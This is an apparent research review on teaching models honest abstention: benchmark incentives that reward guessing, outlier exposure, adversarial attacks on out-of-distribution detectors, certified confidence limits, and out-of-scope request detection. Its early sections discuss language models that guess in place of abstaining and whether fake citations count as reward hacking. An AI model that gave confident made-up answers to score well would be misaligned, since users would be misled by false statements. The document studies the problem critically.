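1. Honest abstention depends on the model's chance of being right.
2. Every definite answer to a nonsense question is wrong, whichever model gives it. Such questions therefore carry no information about which ordinary questions a particular model gets wrong.
3. Training and testing shape what models do, and tests that count only right answers reward guessing.
4. Developers who want honest abstention must therefore train and grade models on their own mistakes.

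SelfAware, an earlier test, covers only half of the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) notes that it uses questions that are unanswerable in principle and leaves out those that are unanswerable only for a particular model.

In image classifiers, the two kinds of doubt can conflict. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network has good reason to be unsure which label applies, even though the photograph is ordinary. When Li and colleagues used label uncertainty to separate these photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, the AUROC was only about 60%. Training a classifier to be unsure about junk therefore doesn't necessarily teach it anything about photographs that contain several objects.

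Kalai and colleagues explain why a language model's knowledge gaps are hard to see from the question. They begin with a model that has only been pretrained, on text without mistakes. Because the model assigns a probability to any statement, it can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those above some probability threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at this classification, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify unless they appear often in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

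A question about one of those birthdays has the same form as a question about Einstein's. The questions differ in how often their answers appeared in that model's training data, and a collection of nonsense questions contains no record of this.

Later training could still teach a model to abstain on questions it can't answer reliably, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 4 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading gives A 60 points and B 64, although B made 36 false statements and A made none. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for "I don't know". They conclude that a few special tests for made-up answers won't change much while the main tests, which developers use to compare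 models, reward guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the same conflict in real models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong over three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

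They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but accuracy also fell from 71% to 61%. With one point deducted per error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

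As a remedy, they still propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they now call an "open rubric". They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric might still guess in ordinary use.

The argument does not establish how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. The later experiment suggests that stating the incentive is not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero under rubrics equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, so they would have done better by never answering, even though the instructions had told them the stakes. They may have been unable to estimate their chance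 of being right, or earlier training may have left them with a habit of answering. Training against the model's own errors may address both problems. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model can become about as well calibrated as frontier models, which suggests that calibration does not require vast knowledge.

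The more basic dispute is over the claim that nonsense carries no useful information. It is hard to deny that the examples themselves carry none. But on the latent-awareness view, they only need to teach the model to act on a signal it already has for its knowledge gaps. The disagreement is therefore about whether one internal signal covers both questions with a missing premise and dates the model only partly remembers.

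### What a fair test would look like

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that current models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 56%. This poor result doesn't settle whether the training generalizes, because the models may lack a good signal of when they are wrong, or they may have one that their wording doesn't reflect.

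A better test is to train a model on some categories of question and evaluate it on a category left out. For instance, the training set could contain problems with missing premises, questions with false premises, and questions with invented names, mixed with questions the model can answer. The held-out category would be knowledge gaps. The test needs three versions of the same model: one with no abstention training, one trained without the held-out category, and one trained on every category.

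Suppose these versions abstain on 20%, 35% and 60% of knowledge gaps. Training on the other categories has then produced 15 of the 40 percentage points possible with direct training, or a little over a third. If even the fully trained version cannot distinguish its knowledge gaps from questions it can answer, the model may have no usable signal to connect to abstention, and a failure to transfer would be weak evidence about nonsense training.

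If abstention on questions that the model can answer rises by the same 15 points, the model has probably just become more reluctant to answer anything. The held-out category also has to involve a different reason for abstaining. Li and Gu tested transfer between topics by moving from a payphone problem to history, but the reason to abstain was still that information was missing. Kadavath and colleagues moved from trivia to arithmetic and programming, but they trained on the model's own successes and failures, so they tested a different kind of training.

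The three views make different predictions for training on nonsense alone. Success on new junk would be evidence against the surface-cue view only if the junk differed greatly from the training examples, and it would barely affect the case for the other two views. Testing on other unanswerable questions better distinguishes the surface-cue view from the latent-awareness view. The most informative test uses questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, because only the latent-awareness view predicts that abstention will rise on these and stay low on questions the model can answer. The latent-awareness predictions assume broad pretraining, so they do not apply to a small classifier that has seen only ten kinds of object.

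| Test after training on nonsense | Surface-cue view | Latent-awareness view | Own-errors view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New junk | Unsure only if it resembles the training junk | Unsure on any junk that the pretrained model can already recognise | May improve, but this is not evidence of honest abstention |
| Out-of-scope inputs | Often confident, especially if they resemble real examples | Unsure where the model already represents that the input does not fit the task | May improve, but ranking of right and wrong answers within the task does not |
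| Other unanswerable questions | Little change unless the wording or format is similar | Abstention rises across many kinds after little practice | May improve without any effect on knowledge gaps |
| Knowledge gaps | Abstention follows resemblance to the training nonsense, not the chance of being right | Abstention rises on gaps and stays low on questions the model can answer | No selective rise until training includes the model's own mistakes |
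| Internal representations | A new detector for the practised kind of nonsense | An existing signal stays much the same but affects the answer more | No better internal separation of right answers from wrong ones |

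## Do classifiers stay unsure on junk they never saw, including junk built to fool them?

On the surface-cue view, a classifier trained on one kind of junk should remain confident on junk that looks different. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by using outlier exposure to train classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred other classes. The training outliers were small photographs from the web. They then tested both classifiers on eight other kinds of outlier.

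To compare networks, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of the outliers fell below. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test pictures that also fell below it (false alarms), before and after outlier exposure.

| New outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 → 0.7 | 54.3 → 12.1 |
| Two-valued noise | 47.6 → 0.5 | 39.0 → 17.1 |
| Computer-drawn blobs | 16.2 → 0.6 | 58.0 → 12.1 |
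| Textures | 42.8 → 12.2 | 71.5 → 54.4 |
| House numbers | 28.8 → 4.8 | 69.3 → 42.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 47.5 → 17.3 | 70.4 → 49.8 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 38.7 → 12.1 | 74.0 → 57.5 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5 → 28.0 | 64.9 → 62.1 |
| **Average** | **34.9 → 9.5** | **62.7 → 38.5** |

After training, both classifiers did best on noise and blobs, which look least like web photographs, so they can't merely have learned what their training outliers look like. The results on scenes and textures are weaker evidence, because a web collection this large very probably contains similar pictures. Both classifiers still did worst on each other's photographs, which are closest to their own.

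A third classifier, trained on house numbers, also became better at rejecting emojis, although the outliers used in its training were natural photographs. Its false alarms on emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The 2025 experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues, described above, gave a broadly similar result.

Transfer to noise is less reliable than the CIFAR results suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs from other ImageNet classes as outliers. Its average false alarm rate fell from 66.3% to 14.0%, but the rate on two-valued noise only fell from 51.7% to 49.0%, and the rate on Gaussian noise was still 45.4%. Part of the problem was that the network's output did differ on noise, but its top probability didn't show this well. When the team replaced the top probability with a score that uses every class's probability, the AUROC for Gaussian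 noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Outlier exposure also improved calibration on a test that mixed ordinary pictures and outliers in equal numbers and counted every answer to an outlier as wrong. For CIFAR-10, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 points. Lower confidence on the outliers could account for all of this, so the result doesn't show that confidence became more accurate on ordinary pictures. Training with outliers may also help on ordinary pictures. In a different experiment, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from the start, rather than only at the end, misclassified 4.26% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 5.16% for a network that never saw outliers. But we can learn little from this gain in accuracy about which mistakes the network makes with low confidence.

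### Text classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained three text classifiers in the same way, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. For text, they set the threshold to catch 90% of the outliers, so these figures can't be compared with those for images.

| Text classifier | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a newsgroup message | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Type of question | 43.5% | 0.8% |
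| Positive or negative film review | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The test outliers came from ten sources, including emails, photo captions and restaurant reviews. These are meaningful text rather than noise, and some of them have a right answer. One source for the film-review classifier was film reviews from IMDB. With outlier exposure, the AUROC for distinguishing these from the classifier's usual reviews rose from 54% to 86%, which counts as a success on this test. But an IMDB review is still positive or negative, and the classifier could presumably have judged many of them correctly, so low confidence on them is a fault if the goal is honest abstention.

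### Which outliers work

The outliers that failed are better evidence of what the networks learn. Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers by adding noise to ordinary training pictures. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting anything else, as the surface-cue view predicts.

Pictures from a generator did little better. The team trained classifiers with Lee and colleagues' generated edge examples, and then added outlier exposure.

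| Training | CIFAR-10 false alarms | CIFAR-100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 66.6% |
| With generated outliers | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| With generated outliers, then web photographs | 11.8% | 49.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the generated outliers increased false alarms, although the AUROC rose slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Lee and colleagues' method, because they had tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all the outliers, which is a fairer test of generalization because developers can't tune a system for junk they haven't thought of.

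More varied outliers also help, up to a point. The team measured detection with a precision-recall score, on which a perfect detector gets 100% and guessing would get about 17% on their mix of pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59.2%. Using ten classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers raised the score to 78.5%, 30 classes raised it to 85.1%, and 50 classes to 85.3%. Further classes barely helped, although web photographs raised the score to 90.5%. The number of pictures mattered much less. A sample of 50,000 from the web collection of 80 million worked almost as well as the larger share the team normally used.

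In the opposite direction, using CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because ten classes of outliers had been enough to help the CIFAR-10 classifier considerably. Perhaps the pictures were also too similar to the classifier's own. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks, so the classifier was trained to be certain about CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and completely unsure about CIFAR-10's trucks.

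Training outliers that are too different from the real data also cause trouble. With text, detection improved significantly when the team processed the Wikipedia sentences to make them more like the classifier's own data. Without this step, they suggest, a network may separate the two sets by easy cues. A difference in punctuation would be enough. When the team gave difficult outliers more weight in training, the classifier improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

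Networks seem to rely on the easiest cue, but training on varied, realistic outliers can make that cue useful on a wide range of new junk.

### Pretrained models need fewer outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained most of their image classifiers from scratch, so the networks had to learn much of what they knew about unfamiliar pictures from the outliers. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) asked in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* how many outliers a detector needs. Their task is simpler than classification. One class, such as aeroplanes, counts as normal, and the detector has to flag pictures from all the other classes.

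Even without pretraining, classifiers needed few outliers to beat earlier methods that used none. On 30 ImageNet classes, the best of those methods had an AUROC of 91.6%. An ordinary two-way classifier beat this when trained to separate the normal class from about 256 random photographs. A single outlier could give 79.3% if the researchers searched for the most helpful one and used a method that groups normal pictures tightly together. With the least helpful single outlier, the two-way classifier scored 26.3% on ten of these classes, far worse than guessing.

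Pretraining removed the need for outliers on some tests. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs. Liznerski and colleagues gave it no training pictures for the task and checked whether each test picture fitted "a photo of a [normal class]" better than "a photo of something".

| Dataset | Trained from scratch with outliers | CLIP with no further training | CLIP trained further with outliers |
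|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

The first three rows fit the latent-awareness view well. CLIP already represented the difference between an aeroplane and other things, and a suitable question was enough to reveal it. The view fits the digits less well, because CLIP was close to guessing on them, and training on outliers (handwritten letters) supplied most of the ability it lacked.

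Random photographs also help little when the anomalies are subtle, because they don't teach a network what those anomalies look like. On a dataset of manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws, training with ImageNet photographs as outliers gave an AUROC of at most about 70%, while the best specialised method reached about 99%.

The "new" inputs may also not be very new to a model like CLIP, whose training captions must have covered most everyday objects, including the other classes in CIFAR-10. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern and note that CLIP's developers removed training pictures that overlapped with their tests and saw only an insignificant average drop in performance. But removing those pictures doesn't remove CLIP's general familiarity with cats and trucks. A detector that only has to pick out aeroplanes also has an easier task than a classifier that must lower its confidence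 on anything outside a long list of classes.

### Scrambled text

Pretraining on text did not have the same effect on confidence. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after further training on several classification tasks. In one, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, the model still gave the same answer in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%.

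The same overconfidence appeared with all nine ways of making nonsense. Label smoothing, a close relative of the confidence penalty, roughly halved the calibration error on ordinary sentences, but the model still kept its original answer 81.9% of the time when the words were rearranged, compared with 82.4% without label smoothing.

One reason may be that the tasks barely require word order. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on only shuffled film reviews, and it still classified 92% of normal reviews correctly, compared with 94% for a model trained on normal ones. If the words alone are usually enough to tell whether a review is positive, high confidence on a shuffled review is more reasonable than it looks, because the model may well recover the original's verdict. Training the model to reject shuffled reviews teaches it to abstain on scrambled text, which is sensible but different from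 abstaining when it is likely to be wrong.

Gupta and colleagues then trained models to recognise nonsense. A model trained on examples of all nine kinds, with an extra "invalid" class, caught 97% of nonsense in the two-sentence task, but its accuracy on normal sentences fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. A model trained for high entropy on nonsense caught 89% with a confidence threshold. The ordinary model with a confidence threshold caught only 58%.

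Those models had seen every kind of nonsense in the test, so the researchers also trained models with the extra class on just one kind each. The table shows the percentage of each kind that four of these models rejected. "Copied and sorted" examples replace the second sentence with the words of the first in alphabetical order. "Shortened" sentences have lost the half of their words that mattered least to the model. "Imitated" sentences come from a crude translation program that the researchers trained to write the second sentence from the first.

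| Trained on | Sorted | Copied and sorted | Shortened | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 100% | 99% | 29% | 49% |
| Copied and sorted | 75% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Shortened | 91% | 98% | 95% | 42% |
| Imitated | 25% | 37% | 59% | 99% |

Training on sorted sentences carried over almost perfectly to other rearrangements, including shuffled and reversed ones, but poorly to shortened sentences. These keep their remaining words in the normal order, so a model that relies on disordered words will miss them. Transfer in the other direction was much better. A model trained on shortened sentences caught most sorted ones, probably because it had to learn something about grammar that also applies to disordered text. Training on copied and sorted sentences was the least useful of the four, probably because the two sentences then contain exactly the same words, an easy cue that nearly all other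 nonsense lacks.

The imitated sentences suggest that a model can learn to reject text that makes sense. People who judged a sample of these sentences called only 80% of them meaningless, but the model trained on them rejected 99%. The model had probably learned the translation program's style.

### Text shortened to suit the model

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, made nonsense by repeatedly deleting the word that mattered least to a model's answer, as long as the answer stayed the same. One model, given a passage about Nikola Tesla, correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. When the procedure had cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

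The shortened questions averaged about two words. People who saw them scored 32% on the reading task, down from 81% with the full questions. The models were older and smaller than RoBERTa, but the result was not limited to one of them. In the two-sentence task, a second model with a different design gave the same answer to 81% of the inputs shortened for the first.

Feng and colleagues next trained each model to give high-entropy predictions on its own shortened inputs, then ran the procedure again. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", at 52% confidence. Shortened questions about passages averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3, and people's score on them rose to 52%. Accuracy on full questions did not fall. The improvement was smaller on the other two tasks, where the inputs still shrank to fewer than three words. Length is only an indirect measure of doubt, because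 the procedure stops when the answer changes, however confident the model is.

Training on inputs of the same length with randomly chosen words removed brought no improvement, whereas random web photographs worked well in outlier exposure. Perhaps random deletion usually removes a word that the model relies on, so the model is already fairly unsure and has little to learn. The search finds inputs on which the model is confident for no good reason, so training on them can correct faults that arbitrary nonsense does not expose.

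### Why a small change can restore confidence

Searching for a model's weak points also works on images, even against classifiers trained with ordinary outlier exposure. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. A classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly gave it low confidence. They then searched for the most damaging change that altered no pixel value by more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is hardly visible, but it made the classifier highly confident.

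This is because many tiny effects can add up. A small colour photograph of this type has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a chimpanzee 10% for every class, and that changing any one number by 0.01 can move the score for "dog" by 0.002 relative to all the others. Changing every number in the direction that raises the score for "dog" produces a gap of 3,072 × 0.002, or about 6.1, which softmax turns into a confidence of 98%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically producing a gap of about 0.002 × √3,072, or 0.11, and leaving the confidence at about 11%.

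Real networks are only roughly linear over such a small range, but the example shows why training on more outliers may not help. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the training pictures themselves. A random photograph almost never contains the particular combination of changes that would raise confidence, so the network is rarely trained on such combinations.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by using the search to alter every test outlier but not the real photographs. An AUROC below 50% means that the altered outliers usually get higher confidence than the real photographs.

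| CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 photographs, unaltered | CIFAR-100 photographs, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 13.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% |

On altered house numbers, the network with outlier exposure scored 3.7% and the ordinary one scored 10.6%. Outlier exposure therefore gave no protection on either set of photographs against someone who could search for a change that fools the network.

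### Training on the worst case

One remedy is to include the search in training, which Hein and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on runaway confidence. For each outlier, their method looks for the nearby picture on which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there. If the network becomes unsure even on the most misleading picture the search can find, it should be unsure on the other nearby pictures too.

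Training on the worst case seemed to work in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an AUROC of 74.5% on altered CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 11.0% for outlier exposure, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 89.3%.

The following year, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked such networks with more varied searches. The AUROC on altered CIFAR-100 photographs was now 4.0%. They had also changed the network design and the training outliers, so the stronger attack may not fully explain the difference. They found that this kind of training is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness. A related defence, ATOM, reached only 21.7%.

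This training can hide a weakness without removing it. Most searches for inputs that fool the network follow the slope of its confidence, making whichever small change raises it fastest. Training for low confidence can make the network's output flat around an outlier, which leaves the search with no slope to follow even if confidence is high a little further away. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their searches from several points and included one method that doesn't use slopes, but even then a failed search can't prove that no high-confidence input exists.

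### Certified limits on confidence

A *certificate* avoids this difficulty by proving that the confidence stays below some limit for every picture in a given region. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved such limits with interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

Suppose one unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is largest when a is at its highest and b at its lowest, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. It is smallest in the opposite case, 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. After a ReLU, the next layer receives something between 0 and 0.9. Repeating this for every unit gives an upper limit on how far any class score can rise above another. If the limit is 1 for each pair of ten classes, the confidence can't exceed

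1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 23%.

The limit is usually higher than the true maximum because the calculation assumes every unit takes its worst value at once, even when no single picture could cause this. In a network without special training, the limit is too high to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained networks to lower the limit itself on outliers. For the chimpanzee, one of their networks was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% confidence under any change to the picture within the allowed 0.01.

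The mathematics holds for any picture, but whether the limits stay low on new kinds of outlier has to be tested. They stayed low for a network that reads house numbers. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, its guaranteed AUROC was at least 97% on all four test sets in the main comparison, three of photographs and one of noise. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% from ordinary training.

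CIFAR-10 was much harder. When the team applied the method to all training outliers, it guaranteed an AUROC of about 54% on altered CIFAR-100 photographs, but the AUROC on unaltered ones fell to 70%, worse than with ordinary training. The outlier collection still contained objects from CIFAR-10 classes, and a network can't be certain about a cat in one dataset while being provably unsure about every image near a similar cat in another. Requiring guarantees for only the easiest 80% of outliers raised the AUROC on unaltered photographs to about 86% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42%.

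Meinke and colleagues reduced this drawback by using two networks. A small one estimates the probability q that a picture belongs to the real data, and a large one classifies it. The combined confidence in a class is q times the large network's probability for that class plus (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. Even if an attacker makes the large network certain, the combined confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes and q certified to be at most 5%, that limit is 14.5%. Only the small network needs to be certified, so the large one can have any design.

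The combined system classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, the same as ordinary training, and had an AUROC of 98.3% on unaltered house numbers. On altered ones, its AUROC was guaranteed to be at least 53.3%, which would be poor for unaltered pictures, but the network with outlier exposure alone scored 0.0% under attack. When the system was trained to classify larger photographs of animals, the guarantees for pictures of flowers, aircraft and cars were between 57% and 68%. For CIFAR-100, they were 23% or less on every test set in the main comparison.

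These averages over all thresholds also make the methods look better than a practical test would. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, can guarantee a useful rejection rate for altered outliers at a threshold that keeps 95% of real pictures.

### Guarantees far from the data

Unlike certificates around individual pictures, an earlier method from Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) addresses the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. It adds simple estimates of how common an input is among real examples and among outliers, and uses them to move the output towards equal probabilities as the distance from the training data grows. It also limits confidence in regions around random noise. But the estimates are too crude to separate photographs from one another,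 and Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated that the method's guarantees for small pixel changes gave no useful limit on confidence.

The two-network system has both kinds of guarantee. The final layer of its small network multiplies values that can't be negative by weights that Meinke and colleagues force to be negative. The proof assumes that at least one of these values keeps growing as an input moves away from the data in a given direction, which held wherever they checked. The score for "real" then falls without limit, so q approaches zero and the probability of each class approaches 1/K.

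| Method | What it guarantees | Where | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Nothing | – | Expensive training and unreliable results |
| Density estimates | Nearly equal probabilities; a limit on confidence around noise | Far from the data; near random noise | No useful guarantee near photographs |
| Certified training of one network | A limit on confidence | Small changes around a given picture | Poorer detection of unaltered outliers on CIFAR-10 |
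| Certified small network plus classifier | A limit on confidence; nearly equal probabilities | Small changes around a given picture; far from the data | An extra network; weak guarantees with many classes |

All four methods also depend on a suitable collection of training outliers. The certificates for small changes hold only if an attacker starts from a given piece of junk and stays close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's fooling images came from a search that could change a picture by any amount, so a certificate for the starting picture would not have limited the confidence of the final one.

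## Do classifiers and reading systems notice inputs just outside their scope?

Outlier exposure made classifiers much better at rejecting noise, textures and unrelated text, but people rarely send these to a real system. They are more likely to ask for something close to what it does. For example, someone might tell an assistant that can send text messages to "create a contact labeled mom". The request is short and grammatical, and "mom" also appears in requests the assistant supports. Its style doesn't distinguish it from those requests, so the system has to recognize that the task itself is unsupported.

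*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, similarly separates near test sets, which differ from the training data only in meaning, from far test sets, which also differ obviously in style or domain. A CIFAR-10 classifier can reject a handwritten digit because it doesn't look like a photograph, but to reject a small photograph of a bottle, the classifier has to detect that the object fits none of its ten classes.

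### Near and far images

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same rules. The near test sets for CIFAR-10 were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both contain small photographs of objects. The far sets contained handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For outlier exposure, the study used photographs from 597 ImageNet classes, after excluding classes that appear in the test sets or relate to CIFAR. This avoids the problem of a web collection that contains unlabelled CIFAR-10 objects, such as cats and trucks.

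The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing images like those a classifier was trained on from unfamiliar ones. The baseline uses an ordinary network's top probability.

| Classifier | Near: ordinary | Near: outlier exposure | Far: ordinary | Far: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
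| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.0% | – | 85.2% | – |

For ordinary networks, the drop from far to near is under three points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the near sets are easier. The drop is larger on ImageNet, partly because the team sorted its test sets by how hard they were for detectors, having found it difficult to define "near" by meaning with so many classes. Methods also improve far and near detection unevenly, which is better evidence that near inputs are a separate problem. One method, which changes only how a finished network is scored, raised the far AUROC for 1,000 classes from 85.2% to 95.7%, but the near AUROC only from 76.0% to 78.2%.

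Outlier exposure helped more on the near CIFAR sets than on the far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their training outliers looking like Tiny ImageNet, one of the near sets, and conclude that outliers help mainly when the test pictures resemble them. With 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure made far detection slightly worse. The training and test outliers shared no classes, so the network can't simply have memorised the objects. But the near average for CIFAR-100 combines Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training on web photographs barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10. Much of the improvement may therefore come from Tiny ImageNet alone. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also recommends training on near outliers, which is sensible if developers know what near inputs their system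 will receive.

A detector that relies on style would also reject familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, and most detectors do. When the team added corrupted and restyled pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the set a detector should accept, the ordinary network's near AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The team counts this as a failure because the altered pictures still show the same objects. However, the network classified only 54% of the enlarged set correctly, compared with 76% of the original pictures. Some of its uncertainty about the altered pictures was therefore justified, even though the test penalises it.

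Broad pretraining helped somewhat. A simple classifier built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, beat a conventionally trained network on both near and far sets. CLIP clearly beat the conventional network only on the far sets.

### Requests that an assistant does not support

An intent classifier sorts requests to an assistant by what the user wants. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or updating a to-do list, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Some of the out-of-scope requests came from crowd workers who tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents and missed. Others came from prompts on a wide range of topics. Even when the researchers aimed for out-of-scope requests,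 only about 69% of the results qualified, so near misses take much more work to collect than noise.

With a reject class trained on 100 out-of-scope requests, BERT, an early pretrained language model, sorted 96.9% of supported requests correctly but caught only 40.3% of unsupported ones. Without the reject class, a threshold on BERT's confidence caught 52.3%. Each intent, meaning one kind of supported request, also had 100 training examples, but the reject class has to cover everything else. With 250 examples, the reject class caught 59.2%.

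Distant outliers were a poor substitute for real unsupported requests. In a two-step design, one model decided whether a request was supported and a second sorted it. BERT caught 46.5% of unsupported requests after training on the 250 real examples and 1,000 supported requests. When the team added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the unsupported examples and used many more supported requests, BERT caught 40.4%. The comparison isn't clean, because both the supported and unsupported training examples changed, and three simpler classifiers improved. Wikipedia sentences had worked well in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on unrelated text, but a model can learn to tell encyclopedia text from requests without learning which requests are supported.

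Classifiers have particular trouble noticing unsupported requests that fall within a supported topic. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained models did poorly on unsupported requests from the same domain as the supported intents, especially with few training examples and finely divided intents. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) found a similar problem with a detector that tracks features inside a language model. The detector was much less accurate on CLINC150 with a 2-billion-parameter model, apparently because different intents share much of the same internal activity.

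Rodrigues and Vas (2026) also used CLINC150 in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* They trained RoBERTa with the 250-example reject class. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial chat model, the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", but no training examples.

| System | Unsupported requests caught | Supported requests sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reject class with 100 examples (2019) | 40.3% | 96.9% |
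| BERT, confidence threshold (2019) | 52.3% | 96.2% |
| BERT, reject class with 250 examples (2019) | 59.2% | 96.7% |
| RoBERTa, reject class with 250 examples (2026) | 58.1% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, intent list only (2026) | 85.6% | 89.2% |

Claude's advantage comes with more false rejections. Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, and RoBERTa about 10. These estimates come from the reported recall and F1 score, which combines recall with the share of rejections that were correct. Even so, Claude caught 275 more of the 1,000 unsupported requests than RoBERTa did, far more than a general tendency to reject requests could explain. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude may have seen parts of it in training.

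The advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that fine-tuned BERT models detected out-of-scope remarks best on one collection of group conversations, where many remarks fit several intents. Large language models did better with a shorter list of intents.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

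A reading-comprehension system answers a question about a passage by returning a phrase from it. In SQuAD 1.1, a widely used dataset of Wikipedia passages, every question has an answer in its passage. A model can therefore do well by choosing the phrase that best fits the question, without checking that the passage supports that answer.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) created SQuAD 2.0 to test for that check, and described it in *Know What You Don't Know*. Crowd workers wrote 53,775 questions that the passage could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the passage, which in turn had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty. (Someone could look this up elsewhere, so "unanswerable" here means unanswerable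 from the passage.)

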